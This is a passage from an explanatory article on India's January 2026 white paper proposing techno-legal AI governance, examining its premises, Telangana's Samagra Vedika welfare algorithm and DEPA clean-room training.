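# India's Techno-Legal White Paper on AI Governance (January 2026)

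## The white paper and the Indian policy behind it

On 23 January 2026 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India (OPSA) published a white paper titled *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. A. Jain, K. Thakur and T. Agarwal wrote it, according to the Indian Institute of Science's *Other Publications* page. They propose that India govern artificial intelligence through a "techno-legal" framework, without passing a general AI law. Developers would meet some of their legal duties through technical controls inside their AI systems, alongside existing law and public oversight.

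The controls include consent checks on training data, tests for bias, logs for auditors, and limits on what an AI agent (a system that takes actions with software tools) may do. A summary by Independent Directors Databank (2026), a registry for Indian company directors, lists five stages at which the controls would apply: data collection, data protection during processing, model training and assessment, use of the finished model, and agents. Larger or riskier deployments would face stricter requirements. The paper also includes plans for a coordinating group, an expert committee, a safety institute and a national database of AI incidents. These plans come from guidelines the government had issued less than three months earlier.

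### The office and the standing of its paper

The government created the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser in November 1999 to give the Prime Minister and the cabinet what the office's *About Office of PSA* page calls "pragmatic and objective advice" on science and technology. The office has been under the Cabinet Secretariat since August 2018. Its first head was A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the missile engineer who became President of India in 2002. According to The Hindu's *Ajay Kumar Sood appointed Principal Scientific Advisor*, the government appointed the present head, Ajay Kumar Sood, to succeed the biologist K. Vijay Raghavan for a three-year term. Sood was still in the post in December 2026.

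The office has access and the power to convene. The Adviser chairs the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council, according to India Science and Technology's *Office of Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA)* page, and his staff coordinate scientific missions that cut across ministries. The office is not a regulator and cannot issue binding rules, license products or fine companies. For AI, those powers lie with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and with sector regulators such as the central bank. OPSA has to persuade one of them to make its ideas binding.

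The white paper's status is weaker still, because it does not bind even its publisher, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. On the day of release, IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* (2026) relayed an official statement that described the office's white papers as "explanatory knowledge documents". On its web page for the series, *Artificial Intelligence*, the office adds that nobody should take the views in them as its formal policy positions.

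Much of the coverage passed over that disclaimer. In *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*, written for the technology-policy site Medianama, Bansal (2026) presented the paper as an account of how India intends to govern AI, and the law firm AMLEGALS called it a policy roadmap. They had some reason to, since Sood's statement at the release said the techno-legal approach "offers a viable pathway", and most of the institutions in the paper were already government policy. The paper probably carries weight where it repeats that policy and is a suggestion where it goes further.

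The white paper is the second in a series called "Emerging Policy Priorities for India's AI Ecosystem". The first, from December 2025, covered access to AI infrastructure (computing power, datasets and models). Jain, who wrote it, wanted India to treat this infrastructure as a shared national resource and make it "available and affordable" to a wide set of users, as Asia Insurance Post summarised the proposal. A third paper, on building foundation models in India, followed in March 2026.

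### From an advisory group to the 2025 Guidelines

In 2023 the government set up a high-level advisory group on AI, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser. The group formed a subcommittee on governance, whose members included Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras; Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank; and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT, a volunteer-run technology think tank. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report for comment in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, industry associations, companies and individuals.

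In July 2025 MeitY appointed a second committee to review the comments and write a final text. Ravindran chaired it, and Ghosh and Sharma were members, so some of the people weighing the public's criticism had written the draft under criticism. The result was MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the "2025 Guidelines" from here on. Sood wrote the preface and unveiled the document in person on 5 November 2025, as Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) records. (A later official backgrounder from the Press Information Bureau places the release at the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, which is a mistake.)

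The committee built the Guidelines on seven principles, or *sutras*. It adapted them from a report on AI in finance that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had published in August 2025:

- **Trust is the Foundation:** without trust, adoption will stagnate.
- **People First:** humans should keep final control of AI systems as far as possible.
- **Innovation over Restraint:** other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
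- **Fairness and Equity:** developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
- **Accountability:** responsibility should follow the function a company performs, the risk of harm and the care it has taken.
- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should get explanations, to the extent that these are technically feasible.
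- **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of trouble and use resources sparingly.

The third principle shapes the rest. The committee wanted sector regulators to govern the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. It preferred to start with voluntary measures, some of which regulators might later make compulsory, and advised against licensing or mandatory approvals unless they proved necessary. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said at the launch that the focus was on "using existing legislation wherever possible".

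The committee found that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks, but its long-term action plan includes new laws for emerging risks and capabilities. The question is open again because the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the paper was late.

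Techno-legal measures have a modest place in the Guidelines, taking up about two pages of the section on reducing risk. The committee recommended them "where appropriate" to support existing policies, and thought they worked best where they had been tested beforehand and the regulator had a clear objective, such as data protection. Jain, Thakur and Agarwal make this one tool the organising idea of the whole system. This change of emphasis adds more to the earlier policy than any single proposal in the white paper does.

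### Digital public infrastructure and the word "techno-legal"

The idea comes out of India's experience with digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems on which government departments and private firms build their services. Aadhaar is the national digital identity system, which a bank can use to check who a new customer is. UPI moves money between accounts at different banks through a mobile phone. DigiLocker stores official documents in a form that other institutions can accept. MeitY's committee argued that poorer countries could deploy AI more cheaply by building on systems like these than by starting afresh, and the white paper presents them as a way to spread compliance tools across a very large population. The idea is also partly diplomatic, because other countries already listen to India on DPI. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About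 Nothing* suggested that drawing on this reputation may help India look relevant in AI while its ability to build competitive systems remains in doubt.

For the white paper, digital public infrastructure matters because its designers put some of the rules into the software. Aadhaar is a simple example, described in iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*. A person who does not want to hand over an Aadhaar number can give a temporary "Virtual ID" instead and cancel it later. Each agency that uses the system also receives its own token for the same person, so two agencies cannot easily match their records, even if they ignore a privacy rule against doing so.

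The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) applies the same thinking to consent. iSPIRT conceived it in 2016, and NITI Aayog published a draft discussion paper on it in August 2020 (Shekhar, *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*). It was first used in finance. A customer's permission to share data takes the form of a digital token, and the data is not shared without a valid token.

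People already disagreed by January 2025 about whether this carries over to AI. That month Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, published an article doubting that techno-legal tools could establish who was liable for harm along a chain of AI companies. But in Paris on 10 February 2025, Sood listed a techno-legal framework among India's priorities for global AI policy, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Second India-France AI Policy Roundtable* (2025). Sharma and another iSPIRT representative spoke at the same event.

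Four iSPIRT volunteers answered Matthan in September 2025 and summed up their philosophy as "architecture enforces what law requires". Two months later, the 2025 Guidelines used almost the same words, in quotation marks, in the passage on the techno-legal approach, and MeitY's committee cited the iSPIRT piece. Matthan sat on that committee, which may help explain why the Guidelines make more cautious claims than iSPIRT about what the tools can do.

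OPSA, iSPIRT and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras then held a roundtable in New Delhi on 22 December 2025, as an official event in the run-up to the AI Impact Summit. Sood chaired it and said that India was ready to adopt a techno-legal approach, as New Kerala's *India's AI Governance Shift* (2025) reported. The moderators were Ravindran and Hari Subramanian, an iSPIRT volunteer who also runs the company Niti AI. Bhat's *High-Level Roundtable on Techno-Legal AI Regulation* gives the fullest account of the discussion. Much of it was about practical trade-offs, such as stronger privacy protection making a model slower or less accurate, and about the need for tools that ordinary users could work with. Participants also raised the difficulty of regulating systems that do not give the same output every time, and the copyright status of what those systems produce.

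At the close of the roundtable, OPSA promised an explanatory white paper incorporating all the suggestions made there, and the paper appeared 32 days later. OPSA says the series draws on wider consultations and expert review. But the 2,500 submissions of 2025 were comments on a different document, and the named participants at the roundtable came largely from the organisers, government and companies. Jhalak Kakkar, who directs the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, was an exception. The same few people and organisations were involved in nearly every step from 2023 onwards. This gave the policy unusual continuity, and it put iSPIRT, which had been promoting the approach for years, in a good position to recommend it at each stage.

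### The law underneath

A techno-legal framework needs some law to implement, and the white paper relies on three existing layers: general statutes, sector regulators' rules, and voluntary standards. MeitY's committee had covered much of the same material in the annexes to the Guidelines, where it matched particular harms to the statutes that might apply.

| Harm | Statutes the committee listed |
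|---|---|
| Impersonating someone with a deepfake | Information Technology Act, 2000; Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023 |
| Training a model on personal data without consent | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023; Information Technology Act, 2000 |
| Advertising an AI service misleadingly | Consumer Protection Act, 2019 |
| Using protected work in AI-generated content without permission | Copyright Act, 1957 |
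| Distorting securities markets with AI trading | Securities and Exchange Board of India Act, 1992; Banking Regulation Act, 1949; regulators' guidelines |
| Discriminating in hiring with AI tools | Separate statutes on disability, transgender persons, wages, and Scheduled Castes and Tribes |

The coverage is uneven. The hiring entry cites four statutes because India has no general law against discrimination by private employers, and a rejected candidate not covered by any of them has little legal recourse.

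The Information Technology Act, India's main internet law, is out of date in places. Section 66D punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer, which covers deepfake fraud well enough. Section 79 is harder to apply to AI. It protects an "intermediary", such as a search engine or a telecom company, from liability for unlawful material that other people post, provided it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the material. A system that writes the text or generates the picture seems to fail that test. The committee thought that many AI systems would not be protected, and asked for an amendment to say how the Act classifies them and who is liable. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), India's new penal code, also covers forgery, defamation, obscenity and cheating by personation, whatever tool the offender used.

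The Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) matters most to the white paper because so many of the paper's technical controls concern consent and personal data. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but it could not take effect without rules, which the government had not yet issued when the Guidelines came out. The government notified the rules in mid-November 2025, with a phased start. The Data Protection Board, which investigates breaches, came first. Provisions on consent managers, the registered go-betweens through which people can give and withdraw consent, were to follow after a year, and the main duties on companies after eighteen months, in May 2027. When OPSA published the white paper, companies did not yet have to meet the consent duties it proposed building into AI systems.

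Sector regulators have gone further in some respects. Since 2022 the Reserve Bank has required transparency and consent in automated lending decisions. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) applies its cybersecurity rules to trading algorithms, and in June 2025 it consulted on guidelines for AI in the securities markets. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) has ethical guidelines for AI in health that call for bias audits and independent review. CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and to keep logs for 180 days, whether or not AI is involved.

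The voluntary layer consists of technical standards, which companies may adopt or ignore. The two most relevant to the white paper are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a standard from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, for testing and rating AI systems for bias. Jain, Thakur and Agarwal see some use in all three layers but, according to the Independent Directors Databank's summary, criticise them as largely reactive because they take effect after harm has occurred and were not designed to follow an AI system from data collection to daily use.

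## The argument for building legal duties into AI systems

Jain, Thakur and Agarwal want software to do some of the work that regulators now do after the event. According to AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, they define a techno-legal framework as one that builds laws and rule-based limits into the design of an AI system. The system then checks that a legal condition is met before it takes the next step.

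The duty to get permission before training a model on someone's personal data shows how a techno-legal system differs from other kinds of regulation. Under ordinary regulation, Parliament forbids unauthorised use and a regulator fines the companies it catches. A voluntary technical standard sets out good practice for recording permissions. A company that regulates itself writes and enforces its own policy. In a techno-legal system, the duty still comes from the statute, but the training software rejects any record without a valid permission and logs the rejection for an auditor.

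The white paper calls its model "law-plus" because the statute stays in force alongside the software, as Independent Directors Databank notes. According to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, the paper acknowledges that many of the tools are immature and unstandardised and have no formal legal recognition. Until a regulator recognises a control, a company that installs it is mostly regulating itself and cannot count on the control as a defence if something goes wrong.

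### The premises

The argument for the approach has four premises, and some are much better than others.

One argument for building legal duties into AI systems is that AI changes quickly and crosses borders, while legislatures are slow and mostly have authority only within their own country. According to this argument, "command-and-control" law, in which the state issues detailed orders and punishes breaches, therefore doesn't work for AI. AMLEGALS calls the delay between invention and regulation the "pacing gap". India's overdue consultation paper on AI is an example. Vaishnaw had promised it within a month, as the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). In December the newspaper reported that MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models.

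But technical controls also become outdated. A bias test designed for one generation of models may miss the failures of the next, and someone has to notice and update it. Doing so is probably quicker than amending an Act, but involves less public debate. Vision IAS's *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026), a summary for civil-service candidates, lists as one of the paper's own difficulties that a model trained abroad may lack Indian safeguards. India can make a foreign developer add them only if the developer fears penalties under Indian law or wants access to the Indian market.

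The Techno-Legal White Paper also argues that enforcement after the harm comes too late. Police and courts usually apply the provisions on impersonation, obscenity and defamation after someone has been harmed. By then a model may have reached millions of people, and DT Next quotes the paper's warning that correcting bias or privacy violations in a system deployed at scale "becomes extremely difficult". This is persuasive for training data, whose influence spreads through a whole model. However, the argument supports prevention in general, and code is only one means of prevention. Drug regulators, for example, test medicines before sale without building legal rules into the product. The threat of punishment is also a large part of why a company would install the controls at all.

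The argument depends on the claim that a machine can check many legal duties. Some are easy for software to check. CERT-In requires organisations to keep logs for 180 days, and software can compare that period with the age of a file. It can also check whether a consent token is valid. MeitY has published a "Business Requirement Document" for consent management under the DPDP Act, which Mondaq treats as a step towards "coded compliance" because it turns the Act's broad principles into an operating framework for companies. Duties to be fair, to take reasonable care, or to collect no more data than necessary are harder for software to check, and most objections to the approach concern duties like these.

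The last premise is that automatic checks cost less than inspection and treat everyone alike. An inspector visits one company at a time, whereas software can run the same test on every transaction for almost nothing. DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026), from an Indian industry body for data security, describes the aim as automating compliance using digital public infrastructure. The savings go first to organisations that already have the engineers. DT Next reports that the white paper itself raises the concern that smaller firms, start-ups and public agencies often lack the expertise to run audits or monitor an AI system in real time. Uniform checks can also spread mistakes, since a coding error harms everyone the rule covers rather than only the people in one official's district.

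### Four pillars and five stages

The authors turn these premises into a design with four "pillars", which AMLEGALS lists:

- **Standardised automated checks**, so that different companies test for the same thing in the same way.
- **Measurable accountability** through audit trails, which let an outsider reconstruct what a system did.
- **Low-cost compliance** through public infrastructure, so that a small company can use a shared consent system without building its own.
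- **Future-readiness**, the vaguest of them, which presumably means controls that engineers can update as AI changes.

*India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design* (Werner, 2026) reports that the white paper identifies risks to privacy, security, fairness, intellectual property and safety at each of the five stages, with controls to match. The grouping below is approximate because several controls, especially audit logs, apply at every stage.

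| Stage | Main risks | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Using personal data or protected works without permission; collecting biased data | Consent-based access; synthetic data in place of real records |
| Protection of data in use | Exposing personal data, or diverting it to another purpose, during processing | Privacy-enhancing technologies; sealed computing environments; access logs |
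| Training and assessment | Building bias or private information into the model | Bias tests; impact assessments; red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers); machine unlearning |
| Safe inference (everyday use of the finished model) | Harmful, false or deceptive output | Screening of what goes in and out; monitoring during use; content provenance |
| Trusted agents | Taking actions that nobody authorised | Limits on what each agent may do; logs of its actions |

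As AMLEGALS reads the white paper, a system that can affect someone's life, liberty, health or access to justice would need an assessment before release, stress tests, later audits and incident reports, while a program that manages warehouse stock would face lighter requirements. A techno-legal team inside each company would install the safeguards and manage the risks during development. According to Vision IAS, the paper also calls for humans to keep supervising critical decisions.

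### Users and subjects

Many of these measures are designed on the assumption that the person who needs protection is the one using the system. The white paper recognises that this is often wrong, and distinguishes AI users from AI subjects. When a clerk checks an applicant against an eligibility system, the clerk is the user and the applicant is the subject, who may never learn that the system exists.

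Users of an AI system can usually read a warning, turn a feature off or choose another product, but the subjects of its decisions cannot. According to Vision IAS's summary of the white paper, citizens in Indian healthcare, welfare and public safety are often subjects who cannot contest the outcome. AMLEGALS reports that the white paper calls for specific protections for people affected by automated decisions in welfare schemes.

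Letting people appeal decisions is one of the best ideas in the paper and also a difficulty for it. A consent screen, an output filter or a label on a generated image can work without the subject doing anything, or even knowing about it. An appeal works only if someone tells the subject what was decided and why, and someone with the power to change the decision listens.

### Telangana's Samagra Vedika at each stage

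Samagra Vedika, which the southern state of Telangana has used since 2016, is a good test because journalists and courts have examined its effects on the people it profiles. The system combines records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The state had it built for the Hyderabad police, tried it in the food-subsidy scheme in 2016, and extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), based on a year-long investigation with Al Jazeera, is the most detailed account of how it works.

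To receive subsidised food, a family must earn less than a set amount and own no four-wheeled vehicle or business, and no member may have a regular job. The software checks applicants against databases that spell names and addresses differently, so it uses entity resolution, a machine-learning technique that estimates whether two records describe the same person. If an applicant's record matches a car owner's closely enough, for example, the software tags the applicant as ineligible. An official then either accepts the tag or gives reasons and evidence for rejecting it.

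Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her food card in 2016. Officials took four years to process her renewal application, then rejected it in 2021 because the Samagra Vedika algorithm had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. A charity helped her trace the car's real owner. Officials accepted that the algorithm had made a mistake but refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which according to the investigation was also untrue.

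It is uncertain how many others lost food this way. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, but that period began before the software arrived, and some of the cancelled cards were surely fraudulent or out of date. In April 2022, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, the Supreme Court of India ordered a field check of the cards the state had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications for re-verification and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5 per cent. This is a rough guide to the error, since it covers only families who applied again, and some of their circumstances may have changed. The state's own figure for cases with a wrongly attributed house or vehicle was lower, at under five per cent.

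**Data collection.** A report by The Reporters' Collective (2020), an Indian group of investigative journalists, has a section on the system headed "No need for consent". A built-in consent check would enforce only the consent that the law requires. Section 7 of the DPDP Act lets the state process personal data for subsidies and benefits without asking for consent again, in some cases by using its own databases. A techno-legal control that followed the law would include the same exception and let most of the data through. Software could do more to improve data quality, for example by rejecting a vehicle record that nobody has updated for years. It is up to the legislature and the courts to decide whether the state may build such profiles at all.

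**Protection of data in use.** A police tool became a welfare tool within a year, and purpose limits could have prevented this or at least left a record. The same is true of a related case described in The Reporters' Collective's *Top ECI official confirm voter data leak* (2025). In September 2025 Telangana's chief electoral officer confirmed that voters' names, photographs and identity-card details had been used beyond their original purpose. The Election Commission had given the state access in 2015 to link voter cards with Aadhaar. The Supreme Court stopped the linking that year, but nobody made the state delete the data. An automatic expiry date would have been a simple fix, but an organisation that runs the servers, as the state did, can usually extend the date.

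The techno-legal case is strong at the training and assessment stage. A state agency could have visited a random sample of tagged families and counted the mistakes before using the system to decide who got food. In 2019 Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's IT department, said the state could produce a person's whole digital footprint with about 96 per cent accuracy. If four profiles in a hundred were wrong, 1.2 million of the state's more than 30 million residents would have bad records.

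A test can measure the errors, but people must decide how many are acceptable. If engineers loosen the standard for a match, the system catches more car owners and wrongly accuses more families without cars. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the investigators that governments have a reason to err on the harsh side, because they must find enough fraud to justify the cost of the system.

**Safe inference.** A well-designed control would probably have caught the error in Bismillah Bee's case easily. "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" are different names, so the system could have required a second matching detail or sent an inspector to the house. It could also have blocked any cancellation until someone recorded that the family had received notice. The existing human check was weak by design because officials had to supply reasons and evidence to disagree with the software but not to agree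 with it, which made agreeing easier.

This kind of control would not have helped her at the next step, when officials stopped citing the car and objected to her income instead. She needed a written reason that officials could not change at will and someone independent to appeal to. The petition to the Supreme Court raised the same problem, that the state had cancelled the cards without a hearing.

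**Trusted agents.** Samagra Vedika was not an agent, since an official made the final decision, but its successor may come closer. In May 2026 Chief Minister A. Revanth Reddy ordered a "unified card" for every resident, with an AI system to track benefits continuously. One purpose was to "eliminate human interface" (Telangana Today, 2026). One planned use is to send each death certificate to the pensions database so that the dead person's name is removed from the list (South First, *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan*, 2026).

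That would save money and is reasonable if the match is right. If it is wrong, a living pensioner loses an income without any official considering the case. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes a similar error in another Indian state, Haryana, where a family database marked living people as dead. An agent-level control could delay each removal for a few weeks and require a visit first. This would restore some of the human contact that the chief minister wants to remove.

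The court order has had limited effect on the state. Maher Bee, another applicant whom the software had wrongly listed as owning a car, won a High Court ruling in November 2023 that she was eligible for a card when the state next issued them. Two months later, Telangana was taking applications for new cards and screening them with the same technology, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). In July 2026 the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, and ASEEM, the charity that had helped Bismillah Bee, asked the chief minister to suspend the unified card, publish an audit of Samagra Vedika, and carry out the Supreme Court's directions, which were by then more than four years old.

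### What legal scholars say about rules in code

Lawyers who study regulation by software would recognize these problems. Lawrence Lessig, in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), argued that the design of a computer system governs what people can do much as law does. Design often governs more completely. A driver can break the speed limit on the way to hospital and explain why to a magistrate afterwards, but not in a car that cannot exceed the limit. The white paper counts this certainty of compliance as an advantage, which it is for a rule such as "keep the log for 180 days".

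Other rules are hard to encode because of their wording. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a ban on vehicles in a park to show that legal language has an "open texture". The ban clearly covers a car, but people can argue about whether it covers a bicycle or a toy. Legislatures leave such words open partly on purpose, so that judges can deal with cases the legislature did not foresee, whereas a programmer has to settle the meaning in advance.

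Fairness is the hardest case because sensible definitions of it conflict. Suppose a fraud detector screens 1,000 families receiving food aid in each of two districts, and 100 families are ineligible in the first district and 200 in the second. In both districts, the detector catches 80 per cent of the ineligible families, and 80 per cent of the families it flags are ineligible, so it treats the districts identically by those measures. In the first district, it correctly flags 80 families and wrongly flags 20 of the 900 eligible ones, or 2.2 per cent. In the second, it correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 eligible ones, or 5 per cent. An eligible family in the second district is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged and lose its food aid.

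Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless the detector becomes perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). In the terms of this example, with *p* as the share of families who are ineligible:

wrongly flagged share of eligible families = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × catch rate

"Precision" is the share of flagged families who are truly ineligible, and the "catch rate" is the share of ineligible families whom the detector flags. If *p* differs between groups, an imperfect detector cannot have equal precision, equal catch rates and equal rates of wrongful flagging all at once. Someone has to choose which of these to equalise. That choice is political, though it may look like a technical setting, and a standardised bias test of the kind the white paper recommends would include it.

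Who writes the check therefore matters a great deal. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system that ran public benefits in Colorado. They unintentionally changed the law while translating it into code, without the public notice and comment that a rule change normally requires. India could reduce this risk by publishing each machine-readable rule beside the legal text and inviting comment on both, though this would lose some of the speed that made code attractive.

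Outsiders must also be able to examine the check. Telangana's IT department refused a Right to Information Act request for Samagra Vedika's source code, saying that the company behind the system, Posidex Technologies, had rights over the code. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) calls such decision systems "opaque". An audit trail is useful only to auditors who can access it, and the agency running the system should not decide who gets access.

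A serious reply to all this is that the old system was bad too. Ranjan told the investigators that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion, which officials had abused, exploiting its opacity. He presented Samagra Vedika as the transparent alternative. Discretion without records does invite bribery, which the poor can seldom afford. But S. Q. Masood of ASEEM, who brought the Supreme Court case, said people could once go to a local official for an answer, and now "the officials just don't know". Both may be right, because the software may have reduced one sort of abuse while removing the person who could correct its mistakes.

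Some scholars think that code can preserve the right to object. In *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015), Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes technology that merely forces people to comply from "legal protection by design", which lets people contest how the technology treats them. By her standard, a welfare system should give reasons in a language the applicant reads, keep paying while an appeal is pending, and name an official who can overrule it. Engineers could build all of this, and it would fit the white paper's emphasis on human oversight. AMLEGALS reads the white paper as calling for people affected by high-impact systems to receive explanations that allow for review or redress.

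But an appeal button is of little use without an enforceable right to appeal, and Indian law offers limited protection. From May 2027, when its main duties begin, the DPDP Act will require organisations to keep personal data accurate when they use it to make decisions about someone. However, its rights of access and correction cover only data that people consented to share or supplied voluntarily, which excludes much of what the state takes from its own databases. The critique *India's AI Policy Landscape* finds the same pattern across the country's AI policy, where "state discretion is more robustly specified than safeguards". For a family like Bismillah Bee's, the useful reform may be an ordinary law against cancellation without notice, a reason and a hearing, and software could then enforce the notice requirement.

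### The trade-offs the authors accept

Jain, Thakur and Agarwal accept that privacy protection can make a model worse, and that the harm may fall on the people least able to bear it. Vision IAS explains that a model may serve a minority language badly if many of its speakers withdraw their data. Adding random noise to statistics to hide individuals has a similar effect, because an error of ten barely matters in a group of 10,000 but can ruin a figure for a group of 50. Jain, Thakur and Agarwal suggest "impact-aware" mechanisms, which would weigh such effects before a developer removes data. This would make one person's right depend partly on the interests of others, and AMLEGALS calls it one of the paper's more controversial ideas.

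Fairness can also conflict with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. To learn whether a welfare system wrongly rejects Dalit families more often than others, an auditor has to know which families are Dalit. Not recording caste makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also prevents an agency from checking whether its software discriminates by accident, through surnames or addresses.

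Telangana shows why neither choice is safe. The chief minister wants to merge the state's 2024 survey of caste, employment and political data with the unified card. Those records would be valuable for a bias audit, but the Internet Freedom Foundation and ASEEM fear that the state would use them to profile people. They say earlier systems of this kind were used to profile voters and to monitor activists, judges and politicians, including the present chief minister when he was in opposition.

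The Techno-Legal White Paper generally advises developers to weigh the risks case by case and document their decisions, rather than follow a single rule. This is sensible up to a point, because a hospital's diagnostic tool and a shop's chatbot should balance privacy and accuracy differently, and regulators can question a written reason. The weakness is that the developer both chooses the balance and writes the justification for it. For example, a welfare department under pressure to cut spending can document a harsh threshold as thoroughly as a generous one.

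Michael Veale and Reuben Binns suggested a more definite solution, at least for fairness and minimisation, in *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World* (2017). A trusted third party could hold the sensitive attributes needed to look for discrimination. In Telangana, such a body could keep the caste records, compare them with the system's decisions and publish only the error rates for each group. The welfare department would never see anyone's caste. The body would have to be independent of the department and have the legal power to demand the system's decisions.

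## Training AI on personal data through DEPA

Using DEPA to train AI on personal data is the white paper's most developed technical proposal. DEPA's designers want to build something close to a trusted third party that computes on sensitive records and releases only the results, although they place much of the trust in hardware and contracts. The version for AI training is meant for cases in which asking each person for consent is impractical, and it relies mostly on other protections. Vision IAS's summary, that the paper would use DEPA "to enforce consent-driven data sharing", fits the original version of DEPA better.

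### From loan applications to training data

The first working version of DEPA, the Account Aggregator system, started in 2021 and deals with one customer at a time. Suppose a woman with an account at one bank applies to another for a loan, and the lender wants to see six months of her transactions. An account aggregator, a go-between licensed by the central bank, shows her a request stating what data the lender wants, why, and for how long. If she agrees, her bank sends the records, and she can withdraw her permission later. Hari Subramanian and Sarang Galada, both iSPIRT volunteers, contrast this with the usual practice under European law, where the same company collects the data, asks for consent and enforces the rules on itself.

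The customer largely loses control of her data once the lender receives it. Neither she nor her bank can see whether the lender uses the records only to assess the loan or also to decide what else to sell her. Microsoft (2022) proposed "confidential clean rooms" as a remedy and the next stage of DEPA, using a loan application as the example. A clean room is a sealed computing environment in which software can process data that nobody, including the machine's operator, is supposed to be able to read.

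Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues, who helped design DEPA, later proposed a version for training machine-learning models. Training differs from lending because a model learns from millions of records at once. Subramanian and Galada think that managing consent on that scale is "neither practical nor effective". The training version therefore handles records in bulk, after the organisations holding them have removed names and other identifiers. Removing identifiers is weak protection on its own, since someone can often re-identify a person by combining the records with another dataset, so the training version adds the clean room, contract and statistical noise described below.

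### A training run, step by step

iSPIRT has published code for the system along with several demonstrations. The one called *COVID predictive modelling* has three imaginary suppliers of data: the Indian Council of Medical Research, the vaccination platform CoWIN, and a state government's pandemic "war room". (None of them took part, and the datasets are samples.) A developer wants to combine their records to train a model that predicts the result of a COVID test. The run goes as follows.

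1. **Preparing the data.** Each supplier, or "training data provider", removes identifiers from its dataset, encrypts it and uploads the encrypted file to cloud storage.
2. **Signing the contract.** The providers and the developer, the "training data consumer", sign an electronic contract that names the datasets and their encryption keys. A contract service registers it and gives it a number. Such a contract can also set the permitted purpose, the privacy limits and the price.
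3. **Locking up the keys.** Each provider stores its key in a digital vault, with an instruction to release it only to a clean room that runs specified software in a specified configuration.
4. **Opening the clean room.** The developer starts the clean room on a cloud service. The processor produces a signed report of the software it is running, a step called attestation. If the report matches the providers' instructions, the vaults release the keys.
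5. **Training.** The software decrypts the datasets inside the clean room, joins them and trains the model, adding noise as it goes.
6. **Releasing the model.** The trained model leaves as an encrypted file that only the developer can open. The records stay behind.

The demonstration keeps ordinary technical logs of the run. The full design has a larger record, the DEPA AI Chain, which stores descriptions of the datasets, contract signatures, attestation reports and how much privacy protection each run has used up. An auditor could use it to trace a model back to its sources. Subodh Sharma, the iSPIRT volunteer who wrote the account of the chain, says it cannot establish whether the data was true or the model is fair.

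At the launch of the government's handbook in October 2026, Sood said that under DEPA "the model travels to the data", as Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) reports. In iSPIRT's code, the data also travels, in encrypted form, to a cloud server that the provider may not own, and the provider keeps the key. This is much better than emailing a spreadsheet to the developer, but a hospital's control over its records then depends on the vault, the processor and the attestation all working properly.

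The contract is also harder to enforce after training. Software can check which datasets and which program go into the clean room, but once the developer has decrypted the model, nothing in the demonstration prevents a model trained for medical research from being used in an insurance product. The hospital would have to discover the breach and sue, as it would without DEPA.

### Differential privacy

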